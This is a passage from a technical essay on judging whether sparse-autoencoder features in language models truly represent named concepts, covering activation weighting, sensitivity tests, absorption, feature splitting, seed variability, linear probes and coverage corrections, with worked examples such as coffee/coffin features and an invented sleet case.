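| All | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 1,280 | 660 (52%) |

The plain share is 16% and the weighted share is about 52%. The twenty strongest activations are all about the concept, so a rater who relied on them would see 100%. All three figures are correct for the same feature. Its median activation is 0.5, and only one in twenty activations at that strength is about the concept, which is the pattern Huben objected to.

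Setting every activation below 1 to zero would leave 200 activations, 120 of them about the concept. The plain share would rise to 60% and the weighted share to 73%. The feature would be more specific but less sensitive, because it would no longer respond to 40 of the 160 cases where the concept was central.

The example also suggests why a threshold harms the reconstruction so little. Removing an activation of size $a$ moves the reconstruction by a distance of $a$, and the training loss is based on squared distance. The 800 weak activations account for 31% of the total activation but less than 4% of the total squared activation. Someone could argue from this for weighting the share by squared activation, which would raise it to 84%. It's therefore important to choose the weighting before looking at the results.

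Rating 1,000 activations for every accepted feature would mean hundreds of thousands of ratings in a large survey. A cheaper design rates perhaps 25 from each band of activation strength, then multiplies each band's share by the proportion of activations that fall in the band:

$$0.04\times1+0.16\times0.5+0.80\times0.05=0.16$$

The unweighted average of the three bands is also 52%, but it matches the weighted share here only by coincidence. It's also best to take one activation per document, because a feature often fires on several neighbouring tokens, and these aren't independent evidence.

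### Text on which the feature should fire

Both shares leave out the text on which the feature doesn't activate. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity because it's hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and because a label may be broader than the feature, as with "Tom". Their only basic check used the Wikipedia sentence about the bridge in several languages.

Tian and colleagues found a way to do this for thousands of features. For each feature, they collected the ten passages that activated it most strongly and five more sampled with a preference for larger activations. They gave all 15 to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of these new texts that activated it.

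They deliberately left out any written explanation. When they included one, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because the explanations were sometimes too general. The "web development" label that He and colleagues tested on the Dart feature was also too general.

A low score could still mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with the activating passages of features that had clear meanings, without knowing where each text came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating passages, and 16 belonged to other features. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83% of the real passages, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. So the features usually failed to fire on text that should have activated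 them.

Tian and colleagues tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and most scored well. However, of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. A feature with a clear explanation is therefore usually, but not always, reliable.

Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also declined with size in seven types of autoencoder on a smaller scale. The plain ReLU type, which Anthropic used in 2024, had consistently low sensitivity. A larger dictionary may therefore have features for more of the concepts on a list, while each feature misses more of the text it should activate on.

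Filtering weakens the study's comparison between dictionary sizes. The study excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. This removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the million-feature ones. The averages therefore describe the more common and probably simpler features, and omit many of the rare ones that a survey of obscure towns would depend on.

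It's also unclear whether dictionary size is the cause. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero. Researchers often increase $k$ along with dictionary size, so to separate the two, the team trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with every combination of three sizes and three values of $k$. They then tested whether features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase.

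| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $k$ | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Average sensitivity of rare features | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Number of features | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Average sensitivity of rare features | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ reduced the sensitivity of rare features by about 15 percentage points, while changing the dictionary size made a difference of only about 2 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to many active features ranking close to the cutoff. If a feature ranks 128th out of 128, a slight rewording can push it out of the active set even though the meaning stays the same. The features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

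They then changed the training to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases. This raised the sensitivity of rare features on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555 in GPT-2, but made almost no difference in Gemma 2 9B.

These results partly conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found higher average sensitivity in dictionaries with more active features per token. But the studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues pooled each text into a single vector and defined rare features as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, so their averages exclude rarer features, probably including those for most individual cities. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries also didn't use a fixed $k$, so the explanation may not apply to them. The decline with size is a reason to test their sensitivity directly.

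Low sensitivity suggests that the explanation leaves out a condition. That alone doesn't overturn a verdict of "central", since a feature for Feynman's lectures still passes. But if a fuller explanation turned out to be "greetings, often to people called Tom", the feature would no longer count as centred on "Tom".

### Coffee, coffins and related features

A feature can also respond to something that merely resembles the concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using published dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They started with a layer 18 feature automatically described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". They wrote sentences to match the four levels of Anthropic's rubric, and the feature's maximum and average activation both rose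 with each level. The feature also fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese.

Another feature, in layer 29, was described as "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". They found a similar problem with a feature described as the word "Morocco", which also fired on "morsel" and "morals".

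Reading weaker activations might not expose this mistake. Coffee probably comes up far more often than coffins in ordinary text, so a random sample of the feature's activations could be almost entirely about coffee. The plain and weighted shares would then both be high. To find the problem, someone has to think of words that look like "coffee" and test them.

Templeton and colleagues tested a feature this way after seeing it fire on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on a typo in ordinary English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. But it did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so "typos in code" was too narrow a label. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

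Ronge and colleagues also tested whether descriptions could distinguish five coffee-related features in layer 18. For each feature, they chose ten terms that should activate it strongly according to its description, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés. They rescaled the activations to make the features comparable, then added up each feature's activations over each list. The highest value in each column is in bold. If the descriptions distinguished the features, the bold values would run along the diagonal.

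| Feature's description | Drinks list | Coffee list | Experiences list | Cafés list | Culture list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | **4.16** |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | **3.38** | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | **1.81** | **4.18** | 3.35 |
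| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

Only two of the five features were the most active on their own list. The lists gave the terms without context, which may have been unfair to the drinks feature, since it fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank". It fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Ten terms per feature is also a small test, and the authors describe their findings as examples, not a representative sample.

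How much this matters depends on the concept. It matters little for a survey that includes "coffee", because several of these features would pass and probably deserve to. It matters more for a survey that includes "the cultural significance of coffee", because the feature with that description would pass even though three of the other features were more active on its list.

The same study found features that fire on almost every token. One in layer 15, described as references to discussions of climate change and its impacts, fired on 96.67% of tokens. No one needs to read any passages to see that its specificity must be low, because

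$$P(\text{concept present}\mid\text{feature fires})\le\frac{P(\text{concept present})}{P(\text{feature fires})}.$$

If climate change came up around 1% of tokens, it would be present for at most about 1% of the feature's activations.

### What the feature causes

To test whether a feature named after a concept also makes the model produce that concept, as people often assume, researchers steer the model with the feature's direction, at a strength set by a coefficient. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that steering one feature at one strength isn't enough to confirm a label. They test a grid, with a range of coefficients for the feature alone, for several features together and for random directions.

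Their clearest example is a Gemma 2 2B feature that they had labelled from its strongest contexts, in which the model points out that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. Steering with a coefficient of −200 lowered this to 61.1%, which fits the label. But it also raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, which could not have been predicted from the label. The text remained fluent, with 98% of its usual variety of words. Each percentage comes from 36 answers to three prompts, so the figures are rough.

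A disclaimer feature in Qwen3 1.7B gave less clear results. Amplifying it should have produced more disclaimers, but at a coefficient of +500 the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model wrote about contemplation and introspection instead. Only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of serious repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, yet the usual detector for broken text flagged none of the steered answers. Part of the change may therefore come from damage to the model's writing.

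Comparing a feature with random directions helps to separate its effect from the effect of any strong change to the model's activity. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison in a further experiment on Qwen. When they suppressed three features together, the model filled some recipes and repair instructions with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the model's activity by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the damage depends on which directions the researchers suppress. But the experiment measured damaged text in Qwen, so it doesn't establish that the "we" voice is specific to the Gemma feature.

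They also screened 50 Qwen features and found no other convincing case. This doesn't show that such cases are rare, because Qwen's writing was already repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style, so they give no estimate of how often such cases occur. They also labelled the features from the models' own answers, and a broad corpus might have produced better labels.

A verdict of "central" is about what activates the feature, so even a clear failure under steering wouldn't overturn it. Such a failure would undermine the separate claim that adjusting the feature adds or removes the concept in the model's output.

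### Checks in order of cost

In a large survey, researchers can run the less demanding checks on every accepted feature and save the more demanding ones for the features that matter most. The cut-offs below are judgement calls, and researchers should set their own before seeing any results.

| Check | What it requires | Result that should overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | A count from the recorded activations | The feature fires on most tokens, and no threshold leaves activations mainly about the concept |
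| Passages from across the range | About 20 random passages and a few minutes of reading | Most passages above half the feature's maximum are about something else |
| Contrasting sentences | 20 sentences about the concept and 20 about similar words or things | The average activation on the similar cases is at least half that on the concept |
| Similar text | Ten generated texts and a run of the model | None, but a sensitivity below 0.5 calls for a new explanation |
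| Weighted share | Between 100 and 1,000 ratings by a language model | The share is below 50% |
| Steering | Hundreds of answers at several strengths, with random directions for comparison | None, but a failure rules out claims about the feature's effect on output |

Earlier studies have also read beyond the top examples. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters looked at each feature's 20 strongest examples and a random selection from lower activation ranges, and expected a clear pattern across both. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength. Either approach would quickly reveal a feature whose middle activations are about other landmarks.

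The similar cases among the contrasting sentences should include both related concepts, such as Porto for Lisbon, and words with similar spellings, such as "coffin" for "coffee". Harder negatives like those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* won't work here. They are passages where a feature with a similar decoder direction fires but the tested feature doesn't, so selecting them excludes every passage where the tested feature fires. The researcher needs to choose the similar cases without first looking at the feature's activations.

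The cut-off for the weighted share is 50% because, on a simple reading, "the most important part" means that the concept accounts for more of the feature's activity than everything else combined. The invented feature would narrowly pass with 52%, but with only 100 ratings the margin of error would make it a borderline case. A low plain share doesn't overturn the verdict, but the report should then state the activation above which the feature is mainly about the concept. For the invented feature, any activation between 3 and 10 would work as that threshold.

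When a check fails, the explanation may be wrong. The researcher should request a new one based on passages from the whole activation range and any contrasting sentences that activated the feature. A rater who hasn't seen the original explanation should then judge the new one. If the new explanation is "words that begin with 'coff'", the feature no longer counts as a coffee feature. If it is "espresso drinks", the feature still passes, with a more accurate name.

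## Working out why no feature was found

When none of the five explanations passes, the survey's result is that the dictionary has no feature for the concept. The model may still have the concept. Templeton and colleagues found no feature for many London boroughs, but Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them.

A dictionary could represent a concept without having a feature centred on it. Suppose it has one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Together, the two specify New York City, provided that "large" excludes Buffalo. A rater would be right to reject both as New York City features, since neither explanation makes the city central. But when both fire, the reconstruction still contains the information that the text is about New York City.

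The right feature may also have ranked sixth, or the explainer may have described it badly. These causes are worth ruling out first, because checking them takes much less work than any check that requires training another dictionary.

### Low ranks and broad explanations

Features that activate strongly but have little to do with the concept can push the right one out of the top five. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and reports that the features with the largest average share of the total activation were less interpretable than the rest, and more often near-duplicates of each other. The ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median autoencoder, and over 30% in some. These percentages are averages over many inputs, so they don't measure how many of the top five places such features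 take on a particular prompt.

A researcher who cares about one concept can read further down the ranking. At 15 seconds per explanation, a rater could judge every feature active on an average token in under 75 minutes. For a long list of concepts, it's more practical to rank the features again using contrasting prompts and read the top 25. Neither method will find a feature that doesn't fire on the prompt, so it's also worth trying a different wording.

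If the shortlist includes a plausible feature with a broad explanation, the next step is to test that explanation on close alternatives. A feature described as "European capitals" that fires on Lisbon but not on Madrid or Rome needs a new explanation. If it fires on all three, the broad explanation was right and the feature was correctly rejected.

Sometimes the feature responds to something close to the concept instead. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they picked the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers concluded that the dictionaries had learned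 something like "the letter near the start". Rewording the explanation won't make such a feature match the list, because the boundary the dictionary learned differs from the one used to write the list.

### Several features that together pick out the concept

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many features it takes to pick out a concept. They treated a concept as a set of examples, and a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. To combine features, they kept only the inputs on which all of them fired, as with the two New York features. They ranked the features by how well each matched the concept on its own, then combined the best two, the best three and so on, up to 20.

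They scored each match with F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of the concept's examples that the features select, $FP$ is the number of other inputs they select, and $FN$ is the number of the concept's examples they miss. A perfect match scores 1.

Across ten image classes and five Yelp star ratings, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best ReLU score from a combination of features. For photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, the best single feature in one ReLU dictionary scored 0.446, while five features together scored 0.768. The gain was smaller for sentences from one-star reviews, where three features raised the score from 0.541 to 0.590. Adding features doesn't always help, because each new one can also exclude some of the concept's own examples.

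The type of autoencoder matters a great deal. When the comparison included TopK dictionaries, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single TopK feature. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries used ReLU, so combinations of features may be more important for them. But these experiments used vectors that summarise whole images or sentences, so the exact numbers may not carry over to individual tokens in a language model.

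Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) give a possible language-model example in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*. They studied 18 words and phrases for states of water, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B. For each one, they listed the 20 features whose average activation rose most from text that didn't express the concept to text that did. The lists for ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet all included a feature described as "seasonal weather and winter apparel". A rater should reject that feature for all five concepts.

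The dictionary may still have a feature for sleet. Cowley and colleagues wanted to know whether words for water share features with the corresponding temperatures, such as −5 °C for snow, so they reported only the shared features. One of the other 19 features on the list for sleet could well be specific to it.

To check whether a concept such as sleet is spread over several features, a researcher can collect labelled passages about sleet and its closest neighbours, snow and hail. If two or three features together separate the sleet passages from the others much better than any single feature does, the dictionary represents sleet through a combination of features.

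### Splitting usually does no harm

A larger dictionary may split a broad feature into narrower ones. This feature splitting need not cause a negative result, because the criterion accepts features for subsets of the named concept. Templeton and colleagues' single San Francisco feature split into two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M, and the new features pointed in similar directions to the original but were more specific. If the named concept were San Francisco, a feature for one neighbourhood of the city would be enough to pass.

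*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a similarly harmless example, in which one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise as features for the letter.

Splitting a feature causes a negative result only if the new features extend beyond the concept. For example, a dictionary might replace its San Francisco feature with one for Californian technology companies and another for West Coast tourism. Together they would fire on much of the same text, but the rater should reject both because each also fires on text unrelated to San Francisco.

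Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with a k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that can use only $k$ features. They increase $k$ from 1 to 15 and look for a jump in F1. For the letter "L", the score rose sharply when the probe could use a second feature. A probe works better here than requiring all the features to fire together, because it can combine evidence from features that fire on different text. For example, a token can't begin with both a capital and a lowercase letter, so separate features for the two should not fire together.

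### Absorption by a more specific feature

Absorption happens when a general feature stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues explain it with the word "short". Ideally, a feature for words that start with "S" and a feature for "short" would both fire on it. But the sparsity penalty is lower if only one fires. If the direction of the "short" feature also includes some of the "starts with S" direction, the reconstruction can be just as good without the general feature firing.

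They showed this in a small simulation with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when another, more general feature did. The autoencoder's unit for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's unit became a mixture of the two features' directions.

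The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B, where a layer 3 feature identified tokens beginning with "S" with an F1 of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead. It was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

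In the centrality test, absorption matters most when the prompt is one of the exceptions. For example, a feature for apples might fire on orchards, cider and Granny Smiths, but not on the word "apple", because another feature responds to that word in any sense, including the company. A prompt ending in "apple" would put the word feature on the shortlist but not the fruit feature. The rater would correctly reject the word feature, and the survey would miss the fruit feature. If the absorbing feature had been for Granny Smiths, it would have passed the test because Granny Smiths are a subset of apples.

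A rater may often have good reason to reject absorbing features as too broad or as representing a different concept. When Zhang and colleagues examined absorption in Gemma 2 2B, the main feature for "s" in one TopK dictionary missed 682 tokens that began with the letter. For 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" fired instead, and this feature also fired on "estanding". About half of the tokens that activated absorbing features didn't begin with the letter in question.

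Absorption can also be gradual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found that, in autoencoders trained on visual data, a general feature could weaken as a more specific one became stronger. The paper calls this soft absorption. In the centrality test, it could leave the right feature active but too weak to rank in the top five.

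Grandien and colleagues check for the complete form by measuring how often the general feature is active when the specific one is:

$$P(\text{general feature active}\mid\text{specific feature active})$$

A value well below 1 suggests absorption. The test for the gradual form uses inputs on which at least one specific feature is active and correlates that feature's strength with the general feature's. A negative correlation suggests suppression.

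Both measures require knowing which two features to compare, and a researcher doesn't know this after a negative result. The researcher can instead write passages that describe the concept without naming it. If a feature fires on most of these passages but fires much more weakly or not at all when the name appears, it's a good candidate for the missing feature.

### Dictionary size and layer

A dictionary with too few features has to leave concepts out or merge them. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the 4M and 34M dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearby features in the 1M dictionary. Rare concepts are especially likely to need a larger dictionary.

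But a feature can also disappear as the dictionary grows. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the smallest dictionary for one model, a feature for the prefix "a" caught 96% of the cases beginning with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the closest equivalent caught only 24%, 34% and 39%, because separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the rest.

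The general feature reappeared in much larger dictionaries. It also no longer disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per input as the largest ones, so the sparsity setting may have been the main cause of the disappearance. Most features were more stable, and about 70% of those in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger ones.

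The test is worth repeating in both a smaller and a larger dictionary. If the concept has a feature only in the larger dictionary, the original was probably too small. If it has one only in the smaller dictionary, absorption or a harmful split is more likely. The training text may also be responsible, since Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different text shared only 26% to 59% of their features.

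The dictionary may also have been trained on the wrong layer. Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model might represent a concept clearly only in earlier or later layers. Chanin and colleagues' letter features, for example, came from layers 0 and 3 of a 26-layer model. The most direct check is to run the test on dictionaries from other layers. If there aren't any, a researcher can train a probe at each layer to decide where to train a new dictionary.

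### Differences between training runs

Huben, who had objected to the name of the bridge feature, also questioned whether sparse autoencoders find the same features consistently. He took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the 1M dictionary and looked for related ones in the list for the 34M dictionary. By his count, 7 of the 22 recurred. He worried that an autoencoder might find or miss even an extremely important feature depending on the random seed, which determines its starting weights.

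A reader replied that the published lists weren't exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing features in the full 34M dictionary. Huben accepted that the lists might be incomplete. Possible gaps in the lists are a serious weakness in the count, because a feature can be in a dictionary without being on a list of examples. The dictionaries also differed in size, so even a complete comparison wouldn't have isolated the effect of the seed.

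Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the effect of the random seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seeds differed. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

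Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

That last figure is surprisingly high. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, the chance of missing it in eight runs would be about 1.3% ($0.58^8$). So some features seem to appear in almost every run and others in almost none. One or two more training runs may turn up a missing feature that is usually learned, but they're unlikely to turn up one that is rarely learned.

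The unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of about 0.87. Its partner in the other run seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A survey that included those abbreviations might have found a feature for them in one run but not the other.

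Still, a feature with no match in another run doesn't necessarily mean that the other run missed the concept. If one run divided San Francisco by neighbourhood and another by topic, their features could fall below the similarity threshold even though both dictionaries passed the test for San Francisco. The TopK results may also overstate the problem for Anthropic's dictionaries, because ReLU autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's were far larger than any in the experiment.

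One check is to train another autoencoder with a new seed and repeat the test. Comparing autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, isn't a substitute because they all started from the same seed, according to what the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose.

### Checking the model's activity with a probe

All the checks so far look for a feature. A linear probe doesn't need one. The researcher labels passages according to whether the concept is present, records the model's vector $\mathbf{x}$ for one token in each, and trains a classifier:

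$$P(\text{concept present}\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

Like a feature's encoder, the probe has a set of weights and a bias, but it learns them from labelled examples, while the autoencoder learns without labels. If the probe succeeds where the dictionary has no feature, a direction in the model's activity separates the concept from the alternatives, but the autoencoder didn't learn a separate feature for the concept.

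Chanin and colleagues used probes in this way for the first letters of words, training them on 80% of the tokens and testing them on the other 20%. No autoencoder's features performed as well as the probes, so the gaps in those features didn't mean the information was missing from the model.

If every positive passage contains the word "sleet" and the researcher reads the vector on that word, the probe may succeed by detecting the word rather than the concept. It's better to use passages that describe sleet without naming it and read the vector at the final full stop. The negative passages should be about snow, hail and rain, because a probe that separates passages about sleet from passages about gardening might only detect bad weather.

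The probe can also overfit. The vector may contain thousands of numbers, and with fewer passages than that, a probe can usually separate the training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Cowley and colleagues avoided fitting anything for a related reason, which is that fitted mappings in high dimensions can produce apparent structure that isn't in the data. The probe should therefore be judged only on new passages, where a second probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance.

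The researcher can then run the same procedure on the autoencoder's reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which helps to locate the problem.

| Probe on the model's activity | Probe on the reconstruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The dictionary preserves the information, probably through several features |
| Succeeds | Fails | The autoencoder has lost it |
| Fails | Fails | The information isn't available in a linear form at this token and layer |

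If no feature is found and a linear probe also fails, the model may still have the concept, because the information may be at another token or layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. For facts such as the names of the London boroughs, it is simpler to ask the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### One negative result from start to finish

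In this invented example, the concept is sleet, and the dictionary has 16,000 features from the middle layer of a small open model. The prompt is "By evening the rain had turned to sleet." The search gives five explanations for the features active on "sleet": "winter weather and warm clothing", "rain and storms", "changes from one state to another", "the last word of a clause" and "words ending in 'eet'". The rater rejects all five.

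The researcher first checks whether the ranking missed a sleet feature. The rater reads the next 20 explanations, and the researcher re-ranks the features after subtracting their activations on versions of the sentence that end in "snow", "hail" and "drizzle". None of the additional features is about sleet.

The next check is whether the explanations hold in new sentences. The winter feature fires on snow, frost and woollen hats, and the rain feature fires on drizzle and thunderstorms, so both explanations are accurate.

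To see whether the two features work together, the researcher collects 100 passages about sleet and 100 about snow, hail, rain and freezing rain.

| Features that must fire | Sleet passages selected | Other passages selected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter weather | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.72 |
| Rain and storms | 85 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.72 |
| Both | 82 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 0.80 |

Selecting every passage would score 0.67, so neither feature is much use alone. The two together do noticeably better, though most of their mistakes are on freezing rain.

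To test for absorption, the researcher writes 40 descriptions of sleet that don't use the word, such as "Half-frozen drops stung her face." The winter and rain features fire on most of them. No other weather feature fires on more than five, so there is no sign of a sleet feature that fails to fire when the word is present.

A 65,000-feature dictionary from the same layer has a closer match, explained as "sleet and freezing rain", but the rater rejects it because the explanation gives the two equal weight. A smaller dictionary and dictionaries from two other layers have nothing better. The researcher then trains a second 16,000-feature dictionary with a new seed, and it doesn't have a sleet feature either.

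Finally, the researcher trains a probe on 800 new passages and tests it on another 200. Half of each set is about sleet and half is about other wet or wintry weather, and none of the passages contains the word "sleet".

| What the probe reads at the final full stop | Accuracy on new passages |
|---|---|
| The model's activity | 94% |
| The autoencoder's reconstruction | 86% |
| The model's activity, with shuffled training labels | 51% |

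The model's activity clearly distinguishes sleet from similar weather, and most of that information survives in the reconstruction. The survey should still record that sleet has no feature of its own in this dictionary, but note that the model represents sleet and that the dictionary captures it at least partly through a combination of broader features. Training the probe before the second dictionary would have given the researcher the same answer with much less compute.

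## Computing coverage and comparing dictionaries

Coverage is the share of listed concepts for which the rater judges at least one of the five candidate features to be central. If 90 of 150 cities have such a feature, coverage is 60%. Each concept counts only once, so a dictionary with eleven San Francisco features gets the same credit for that city as a dictionary with one.

Other papers use "coverage" differently. In *D-Scope* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to image generators, evidence coverage is the fraction of sampled features with enough visual evidence to assess. Its median was 75.3% for one type of autoencoder and 6.0% for another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, also measured a share of features, sampling 1,000 at random from each of their dictionaries for the language model Qwen3.5 9B. In a standard dictionary, 17.2% of the sample responded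 to a high-level concept, compared with 34.8% in a dictionary trained on averages over longer stretches of text. A measure like this doesn't show how many different concepts a dictionary covers, because a dictionary in which every feature was about Lisbon could score 100%.

### Five chances to pass by mistake

A concept passes if any one of its five explanations passes, so it has five chances to pass by mistake. Suppose the rater wrongly accepts a single explanation with probability $e$. If these errors are independent, a concept with no feature of its own passes with probability

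$$f=1-(1-e)^5.$$

If $e$ is 3%, $f$ is $1-0.97^5$, or about 14%, so a dictionary with no relevant features would appear to cover about one concept in seven.

The test can also miss concepts that do have a central feature. If $C$ is the true coverage and $d$ is the share of those concepts that pass, the observed coverage is

$$C_{\text{obs}}=d\,C+f\,(1-C), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C=\frac{C_{\text{obs}}-f}{d-f}.$$

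For an observed coverage of 60%, with $d$ at 95% and $e$ at 3%, this gives

$$C=\frac{0.60-0.141}{0.95-0.141}\approx 0.57.$$

The correction is only three percentage points here, but it grows quickly as the rater becomes more lenient.

| Explanations wrongly accepted | Concepts wrongly accepted | True coverage if the observed figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 61% |
| 3% | 14% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% | 52% |
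| 10% | 41% | 35% |

Decoys provide an estimate of $e$, but a precise correction requires many of them. A rater who passes none of forty decoys could still have an error rate of 7%, which would put $f$ at 30%. The corrected coverage could then be anywhere from 46% to 63%. Decoys also don't measure the explainer's mistakes, only the rater's.

The value of $d$ is harder to estimate. Testing the rater on explanations that clearly deserve to pass shows whether the rater is too strict, but not how often the right feature ranks sixth and never reaches the rater. If the true value of $d$ were 80%, the same observed 60% would mean a true coverage of about 70%. The correction can therefore raise or lower the observed coverage, and a report should give the raw figure alongside the corrected one.

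Errors may not be independent, either. A rater who misunderstands a concept could pass several of its explanations for the same reason, which would bring $f$ closer to 3% than to 14%. To estimate $f$ without assuming independence, the researcher can use decoy shortlists, giving a concept all five explanations from a related concept's shortlist and scattering them among the real ones. The share of these concepts with at least one passed decoy is a direct estimate of $f$.

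### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues found features for about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary. London has 32 boroughs, so the figure probably means 19 of them. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin of error on a share from a small sample. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ concepts, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

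For 19 of 32, the interval runs from 42% to 74%.

This interval treats the boroughs as independent random draws from a larger population, such as all districts of large cities. They weren't drawn at random, and their results may depend on each other because boroughs often appear together in text. If the question is only how many London boroughs this dictionary covers, there is no sampling error, since the list is complete. The interval also leaves out rater mistakes and differences between training runs. Applying the correction above to both ends, with the same error rates, would widen it to between 35% and 75%.

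The 60% figure may overstate coverage because of the rule on subsets. A feature for Canary Wharf would count as covering Tower Hamlets, even if the dictionary had no feature for the borough as a whole.

### Coverage and frequency

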